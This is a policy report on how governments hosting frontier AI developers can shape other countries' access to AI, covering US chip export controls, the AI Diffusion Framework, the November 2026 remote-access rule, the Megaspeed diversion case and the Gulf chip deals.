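# How governments that host frontier AI developers can steer its benefits to other countries

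## What a host government controls and how AI benefits reach other countries

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies can afford to build them, and those companies are based in very few countries. A host government is the government with jurisdiction over such a company. It can tax and regulate the developer and decide which of the developer's products may leave the country and on what terms. Other countries' access depends partly on those decisions. Host governments can therefore do more than most to help or hinder benefit sharing, which means efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits.

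### The hosts

The two main hosts are the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, home of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists mainly these two as "frontier AI states" as of January 2025, and names France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were trying to catch up. The gap remains large, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article on export controls, cites an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China.

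France and the United Kingdom are hosts in a weaker sense. The French government has jurisdiction over Mistral, a Paris company that builds its own general-purpose models, but Mistral trains them on American-designed chips subject to US export rules. British law governs Google DeepMind's London laboratory and its staff, but DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American, and so is most of the infrastructure that serves DeepMind's models. The US government therefore has more say than the British government over who may use them.

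### From the chip to the user

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi wants software that turns a doctor's dictated notes into a patient record and a referral letter. The supply chain for that software starts with chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American company Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A cloud company or an AI developer installs thousands of these chips in a data centre, where they need a lot of electricity and cooling.

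The developer then trains a model there by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters until its answers are good. These parameters, or weights, are a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

A hospital in Nairobi can get access to a model in several ways. With hosted access, the developer or a cloud company keeps the model file, and the hospital's software sends each request over the internet and receives the text. The hospital needs no special hardware, but the supplier can end the service at any time. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, as several Chinese companies do, and a Kenyan firm can run the model on its own machines. Nobody can take that copy back, but the firm has to pay for hardware and engineers. A foreign supplier can also run a closed model in a data centre inside Kenya,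 which may keep patient records under Kenyan law while control of the model stays abroad.

Somebody still has to connect the model to the hospital's records system, test it on Swahili and local accents, and train the staff. Dennis and colleagues note that developers optimise most leading models for English speakers, so this work is larger in some countries than in others. The benefit appears only after this work is done, as shorter queues, better care or lower costs. The hospital also pays a fee abroad, most likely to an American company. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

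### Who has the computing power and who uses AI

Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million and estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

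The CNAS figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite is higher, at about 90% for the two countries together. Part of the difference may come from counting the computing power a country controls rather than the chips on its soil. China's share is also uncertain because of diversion, the passing of export-controlled chips or computing power to users the exporting government meant to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

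*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location is an imperfect guide to who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

AI use is spread far more widely across countries than the hardware that runs it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% the quarter before, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%. The United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, ranked 21st, according to ETN's *Suomi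 jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish trade-press report on the same figures. So a country does not need a frontier developer or many chips to use AI heavily. Hosted access is enough where people have good internet connections, money and skills.

The rate of AI use was 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 12.1 points in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Microsoft attributes the gap to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital skills. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. It also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Dennis and colleagues report that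 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

These numbers are rough. Microsoft scales up anonymised activity on its own platforms to whole populations, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN reports that the next edition will cover more services and should raise China's rate in particular. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot the same as someone who relies on one at work, so it is evidence of access but weak evidence of higher incomes or better services.

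### What a government can do at each stage

A host government can forbid a transfer, require a licence for it, attach conditions, promote it, finance it, or bring companies together to arrange it. The first three depend mainly on export-control law.

In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign destination or person. The regulations cover more than shipments from American ports:

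- An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A re-export is its shipment from one foreign country to another, so a server full of controlled chips that goes from Malaysia to Thailand may need American permission.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.
- Release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even across a desk in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US permanent residents are exempt.

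The rules also apply to many goods made abroad with American technology, so the US government can control chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan.

Hosted access fits these categories badly, since neither the chip nor the weights cross a border. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export until June 2026, when BIS restricted foreign use of two Claude models by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without a general rule. China has had its own Export Control Law since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect that Beijing could hold back its companies' future models as well.

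An export licence can cover a single company's project or purchase. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from the time of the first American rule on model weights, the researcher Lennart Heim said that until then Microsoft had needed a licence to equip a data centre in the Emirates, and G42, an Emirati AI company, had needed another to import chips from Cerebras, an American maker. Governments can also attach conditions to exports. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a rule that requires companies selling chips to China to certify that the sales will not lengthen waiting times for American customers or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. That condition protects domestic buyers, but a government could in principle use similar conditions to benefit recipient countries, for instance by requiring a data centre abroad to reserve capacity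 for local hospitals and universities.

| Stage | Ways to restrict or steer | Ways to widen |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ban sales to some countries; license shipments; require buyers to prevent diversion | Approve sales faster; lend to foreign buyers |
| Data centres | Set security terms for the operator; limit who may rent capacity | Assemble chip, cloud and model companies into one offer; help finance power supply |
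| Model weights | Treat the file as a controlled item | Allow or encourage open release |
| Hosted access | License foreign users; admit only named organisations | Agree access with other governments; pay for credits or subscriptions |
| Local deployment | Few direct tools once the weights are in local hands | Fund connectivity, translation and training |
| Income and services | Few direct tools | Spend part of the tax revenue from AI companies on aid |

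The restrictive tools are strongest near the start of the chain, but the obstacles shown in Microsoft's figures are near its end. A licence also only permits a sale, so if no company finds it worthwhile to sell in Malawi, nothing will arrive even if BIS approves every application. A government that wants to deliver benefits therefore also has to use the tools in the right-hand column, most of which cost money. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see American policy moving in this direction, combining tighter review of access to chips with industry-led export packages.

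### Why a host would share, and what

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for benefit sharing into three groups. The first is inclusive growth. AI could raise productivity and improve health care and education in poorer countries, but without deliberate effort the gains may arrive late or go mostly to the rich. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue foreign control. The third is the host's own geopolitical aims. A host can offer access in return for diplomatic support, win markets from a rival, make access conditional on safety standards, or persuade another country that it need not race to build its own frontier models.

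A state that trusts a promise of shared gains has less reason to race. But if the host shares the technology itself, a lagging state moves closer to the frontier and may decide the race is now worth entering. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of competition in which some kinds of sharing have this effect, so the form of a benefit matters as much as its size.

A related paper, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, sorts the benefits that can be shared into three categories: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. Sharing development resources, such as computing power, data and training for engineers, does the most for a recipient country's self-determination. It also raises the most serious security concerns, because the recipient can use these resources to build what it likes. Access to finished systems is easier to arrange and to withdraw.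 Money is the most flexible for recipients, but it gives them no part in developing the technology, and companies and treasuries may resist paying it.

AI benefits may reach other countries without government action, a possibility that Clare, Manning and Dennis take seriously in their summary of the GovAI report. Users in over 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling quickly. By Dennis and colleagues' count, ChatGPT was officially unavailable in only seven UN member states in January 2025. Microsoft's later figures give this view mixed support, since use is rising almost everywhere but the gap between North and South is still growing. Markets seem to serve people who already have electricity, an internet connection and a language the models handle well, so the case for public action is strongest for people who lack one or more of these.

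In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit-sharing led by Washington or Beijing to entrench the power of both. They cite global health, where countries that supplied genetic resources for research usually failed to obtain the resulting products in return. They would prefer poorer countries to bargain together, or with a large market such as India in the lead. The GovAI researchers partly agree, noting that the dependence that benefits a host seeking influence also harms a country seeking self-determination.

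### Where the influence comes from

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks grow unevenly because each new bank or internet company connects where most of the others already are, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require domestic laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner to cooperate. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after pressure from the United States and the European Union.

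Woodward and Rogoyski apply Farrell and Newman's argument to AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The argument fits hosted access better than chips. A user of a hosted model needs the supplier for every request, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery, so control over chips mostly affects the next order. Farrell and Newman were explaining coercion, so a host that wants to help has to apply their argument differently. Its offer of access has value in a negotiation because it could withhold that access.

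A host government's leverage depends on six conditions. The first is control of something scarce. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding limit on the growth of AI computing power. This shortage gives the United States more leverage, but it also constrains the United States itself, which has more reason to care where each chip goes. The second condition is legal authority, which American law grants more clearly over chips than over remote use.

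The third is the cooperation of companies, which answer to shareholders. A government can block a sale but can seldom force a company to make one. Developers and cloud companies will usually support wider access where buyers can pay, because foreign customers bring in a growing share of their revenue, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe.

Fourth, recipients must have few substitutes. This is largely true of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It is less true of models, because a country refused an American service can download the weights of Chinese models. Fifth, recipients must be able to use what they get, and many first need electricity and an internet connection.

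Last, a host government has to keep its promises. A ministry that rebuilds its services around a foreign model takes on a new risk, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a host that breaks its word may leave recipients more vulnerable than if it had offered nothing. Recipients have reason to be careful, because the Biden administration published a worldwide scheme for access to AI chips in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before the main obligations had taken effect.

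## Country limits on chip exports: the AI Diffusion Framework and the rule of November 2026

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden presidency as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the framework that month. Earlier American chip controls had started with China in October 2022 and reached a few dozen other destinations a year later. The framework required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies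 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said it might be the most ambitious piece of technological statecraft in modern times.

### Three groups of countries

Eighteen close allies had the easiest terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments took steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of them could buy the most advanced chips without a licence once it certified that it would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

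Little changed for Macau or for the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export regulations), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS already presumed it would refuse applications to export chips to these places. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the same presumption applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going.

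Every other country fell into a middle group, about 150 of them by the count of Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, an article for a shipping-compliance company. It included India, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The amount a buyer there could get depended on who was buying and how much:

- **Small orders.** One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, as long as the seller shipped directly and notified BIS of larger shipments. Sales through distributors did not qualify.
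- **The national cap.** Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a limit of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 together. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.
- **Government assurances.** BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government made satisfactory commitments to protect the chips.
- **Validated companies.** A data-centre operator from the middle group could apply for a quota of its own, starting at 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 and rising to 5,064 million in 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), these chips would not count towards the national cap. Applicants had to meet demanding standards, including the security level that the US government requires of cloud services holding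 its most sensitive unclassified data.
- **American and allied cloud companies.** With one approval, such a company could build data centres across the middle group, provided it kept no more than 25% of its AI computing power there and no more than 7% in any single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

### What the national cap would allow

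TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 TPP. Dividing the cap by that figure gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the same number. The small-order allowance is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. Newer chips have higher TPP, so a country that bought them would reach its cap with fewer chips.

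For everyday services, 50,000 H100s is a lot. Suppose one H100 running a mid-sized open model can write 500 words a second across all its users, and a hospital's referral letter is 500 words long. A thousand H100s could then write 86 million letters a day, more than one for every person in Kenya. All 50,000 chips would draw about 35 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Some countries in the group would struggle to supply that much power.

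The cap would have mattered most for training large models. At 40% of its peak speed, an optimistic but plausible rate for a big training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A cluster of 50,000 would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS began to control model weights. So a country could have trained one model of that size in about two months, but only by putting every chip it had into one cluster. In practice, banks, telecoms companies and universities would each have bought some of the chips.

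BIS set the quotas for validated companies at roughly the size of cluster needed to train a model one generation behind the frontier, which is about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. The cap for a whole country was slightly above that quota when the rule came out, but would have been less than a sixth of it two years later. BIS intended this gap so that companies in the middle group could develop any model short of the frontier, but it would have widened every year unless BIS raised the cap.

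### The licence for model weights

The framework also contained the first American export control on model weights. Developers needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used training computation as a rough proxy for capability. It reasoned that stolen weights are worse than stolen chips because a thief can copy weights endlessly and nobody can get them back. The control also covered models trained abroad on American-designed chips.

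Developers could still send weights without a licence to companies based in the allied countries if those companies took specified security measures, even when their data centres were in the middle group. BIS expected to refuse licences to send them to anyone else. An American cloud company could therefore have run a closed frontier model in a data centre in Nairobi, but a Kenyan company could not have held the model's weights.

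The control did not cover open weights. BIS concluded that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and mentioned that small firms had built many of the best translation tools on open models. Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule placed no new restriction on hosted access, so a hospital in Nairobi could still have used an American model over the internet.

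### The objections and the reply

Governments in the middle group objected to being placed there. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission complained that the rule treated some member states worse than others, and argued that selling chips to the whole Union was an opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The cap could also be criticised on development grounds, because it was the same for every country regardless of population. India would have been allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11.

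Chip companies objected to losing sales. Zipp quotes one major chip maker calling the controls "misguided". The industry objected to this rule more than to export controls in general. In its formal comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip makers' trade group, described export controls as an important tool for national security. A buyer refused chips might also turn to Huawei, despite Huawei's small output.

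BIS defended the caps mainly as a way to limit diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. A worldwide licence requirement would at least show BIS where large quantities were going, and a cap would limit the damage if a buyer lied. The caps were also meant to push companies to make the security commitments that earned a larger quota, and to keep the largest training clusters in countries BIS considered safe, so that researchers could learn about the risks of each generation of models before the means to build them spread. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made the economic case that the United States should not move this technology offshore and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

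Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a benefit. If it means using good AI systems, the framework withheld little, because hosted access and open models stayed available and American cloud companies could still build in middle-group countries. A cloud company with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in a single country, nearly three times that country's own cap. If benefit includes technological self-determination, the framework withheld much more, because it left locally owned companies with a smaller share than American ones.

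The rule's defenders had a good case that caps would make diversion harder, but a weaker one for setting the same cap of 50,000 chips for every country. The rule made no allowance for a country's population, income or clean enforcement record unless its government negotiated one. The promise of a higher cap could have been a useful bargaining tool, but the rule never came into full use, and the official list of countries that had earned the increase, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), is empty.

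### From non-enforcement to Megaspeed

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials to ignore the framework. It also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The repeal came eighteen months later. Before then, the administration negotiated separate chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for exporting some advanced chips to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

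The older controls remained in force. They stopped Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, but not from renting them in data centres in other countries. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover this service. The best-known company offering it was Megaspeed, which American investigators suspect of diverting chips.

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* in Tom's Hardware. 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Later reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

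Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China, which would be smuggling, and of renting computing power to Chinese companies, which was not necessarily illegal. American officials who visited its Malaysian subsidiary's data centre found some of the chips still in their boxes, but had no firm proof that any had gone to China. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, relaying other outlets' reports, names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer and says that Alibaba's subsidiaries lent Megaspeed money in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

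The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that Nvidia chips kept reaching the Malaysian subsidiary for eight more months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports Nvidia's response that the Commerce Department had given permission.

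If the caps had existed in 2024, Megaspeed might have reached them. At roughly $30,000 to $40,000 per H100, $2 billion buys 50,000 to 67,000 chips, about as many as the framework would have allowed for all of Malaysia, excluding the validated companies. A cap works even when the seller knows nothing about the buyer's customers. But it would not have shown whom Megaspeed was serving, and a smuggler could still have diverted every chip under the cap.

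By November 2026 the case had become a political scandal in Washington. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, amid reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Three days later Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of leaving the rental route open despite repeated warnings. She cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad.

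### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement rule within a day of Cantwell's letter, and the rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The law firm WilmerHale saw the attribution's wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS skipped the round of comments that usually comes before a rule takes effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

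The main change is a new licence requirement that depends on a data centre's customers. According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the embargoed countries or Macau. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

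Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a Chinese customer across ten small sites.
- The limit covers indirect access, such as a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one.
- A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this reaches chips already installed abroad.
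- If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports them.

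WilmerHale doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud computing, but the bill has not become law. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, the part at risk would be the one that deals most directly with renting chips remotely.

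WilmerHale also points out that 12 million TPP is less than half the small-order allowance in the old framework. But the old limit applied to everything a buyer in the middle group received, while the new one counts only the computing power that goes to companies from embargoed countries. A data centre with no such customers can therefore grow to any size without reaching the new limit.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, which also applies to American cloud companies. With these five additions, about 45 countries are now subject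 to licence requirements for these chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more.

The rule also formally repealed the framework, including its country groups, national caps, programme for validated data centres and control on model weights, but BIS kept the framework's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. Without a general control on weights, the government has dealt with hosted models by writing to individual companies, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

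### What each approach means for an honest buyer

For example, a Kenyan cloud company might have wanted 5,000 H100s to serve local hospitals and banks. The order would have come to 79 million TPP, about three times the framework's small-order allowance and a tenth of Kenya's cap, so the seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach a firm purchase order. BIS would probably have approved it if the application came early. If other buyers had already used up the cap, BIS would have refused, however careful the company was. The company could then have tried to become a validated company, which involved costly security work, or asked the Kenyan government to negotiate a higher cap.

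Under the November rule, the same company needs no licence and can buy as much as it wants. The supplier must ask the company who its customers are and who owns them, and must warn it that later serving Chinese companies above the threshold would require permission. An honest company can meet these demands, but it must collect ownership records from its customers and show them to a foreign supplier.

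A Brazilian company would have been in the same position as the Kenyan one under the framework. Under the November rule, it needs a licence for any number of advanced data-centre chips, including small orders that the framework would have allowed without one. The rule doesn't require a licence for a competitor in São Paulo with an American parent.

| Buyer with no Chinese customers | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
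|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company, 1,000 H100s | No licence if it buys directly from the exporter | No licence; supplier checks its customers |
| Kenyan company, 5,000 H100s | Licence, likely until the national cap is full | No licence; supplier checks its customers |
| Brazilian company, 1,000 H100s | No licence if it buys directly from the exporter | Licence, decided case by case |
| Brazilian company, 5,000 H100s | Licence, likely until the national cap is full | Licence, decided case by case |
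| American cloud company in Brazil | Within its own quota, once approved | No country licence; monthly reports |

For honest buyers in most middle-income countries, screening by customer is better than country limits. A company's order doesn't depend on how much other companies in its country have bought, and the burden falls on companies that sell to the customers the United States wants to exclude. The five named countries are worse off in some ways, particularly their smaller buyers. Countries that already needed licences before 2025, such as Vietnam and Pakistan, gain little from the repeal.

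Screening also makes an honest buyer's business less predictable. The framework published three years of caps in advance, and BIS planned to show online how much of each cap remained. The November rule does not set out how BIS will weigh most applications from data centres. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed licence could hold up a project, drive away a major customer and reduce the value of the project's chips as collateral. Lenders are likely to charge for that risk, and a locally owned company will find the extra cost harder to absorb than an American cloud company with its own cash.

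Some honest companies will lose business. A Malaysian data centre that has lawfully rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company must now get a licence or give up most of that revenue. The restrictions also cover countries other than China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti among them. Few companies there would want 750 H100s, but a regional data centre still has to check the ownership of those that ask to rent chips, and may decide that serving them is not worth the effort.

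Screening addresses the diversion risk raised by the Megaspeed case, because a supplier would have had to find out about Alibaba even if the operator had a Singaporean headquarters. But the supplier relies on information from the data centre itself. An operator willing to smuggle chips is probably willing to lie about its customers, and the presumption against operators that stay silent does not catch a convincing lie. A cap does not depend on anyone's honesty, so the two methods could work together. BIS could, for example, screen customers everywhere and set a high limit only where inspections have found missing chips.

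In the five named countries, a buyer's chances of getting a licence also depend on its government. BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments a reason to police their own data centres. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That disclosure may now be the quickest way for a Malaysian company with nothing to hide to get a licence, but the company cannot control how well its government enforces the requirement on others.

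## Negotiated chip sales to the Gulf states and China

With the country caps gone, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales one buyer at a time. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and China each got different terms, and the administration asked each for something in return. Governments with money to invest can get far more chips this way than any cap would have allowed, but those without it may not get to negotiate at all.

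### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

During his Gulf tour in May 2025, President Trump joined the Emirati president in Abu Dhabi to unveil a plan for a campus of data centres that would draw 5 gigawatts of power and that G42, the Emirati AI company, was to build. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), American companies would operate the data centres and sell their own cloud services from them. G42 (2025) describes the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, as a cluster it is building for OpenAI together with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

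The official announcement gave no number of chips, but Reuters reported that week that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Lennart Heim estimated that the finished campus, at 5 gigawatts, would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s (The National, 2025). That is roughly six million H100-equivalents, more than a third of Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world.

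In return, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones it got at home, according to the White House. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had renewed this promise. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Emirati officials often mention a much larger pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, which the UAE had made two months before Trump's visit. That is about two and a half times the country's annual output. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) explains that the pledge covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, so it is a poor guide to what the UAE promised in exchange for the chips.

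Saudi Arabia's deal went through Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched just before Trump arrived. Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time. The Saudi government pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion that November. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so an American developer should be one of the main users there too.

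Six months after the visit, the Commerce Department licensed exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Pietsch (2025) reported that both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements (*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, sees the sale as a core part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

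A GB300 has a TPP of at least 40,000, so each approval covered at least 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice the abandoned framework's three-year cap for a whole country. But 35,000 chips is only 7% of the 500,000 a year in the Reuters report. At Heim's ratio of 2 kilowatts a chip, they would use about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. The Emirati ambassador announced that the first batch reached the UAE in May 2026, according to Ata in *Al Otaiba*, who did not report how many chips it contained.

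BIS loosened the terms for the UAE in July 2026, citing the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war with Iran. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule BIS published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and ten companies import advanced AI chips without a licence. Two of the companies are Emirati (G42 and its cloud business Core42) and eight are American (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI).

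Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned corporations and government contractors. Aleria, an Emirati company, is not on the list. It agreed in March 2026 to buy Nvidia systems for sensitive government and business data, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). The rule did not ease licensing for Saudi Arabia.

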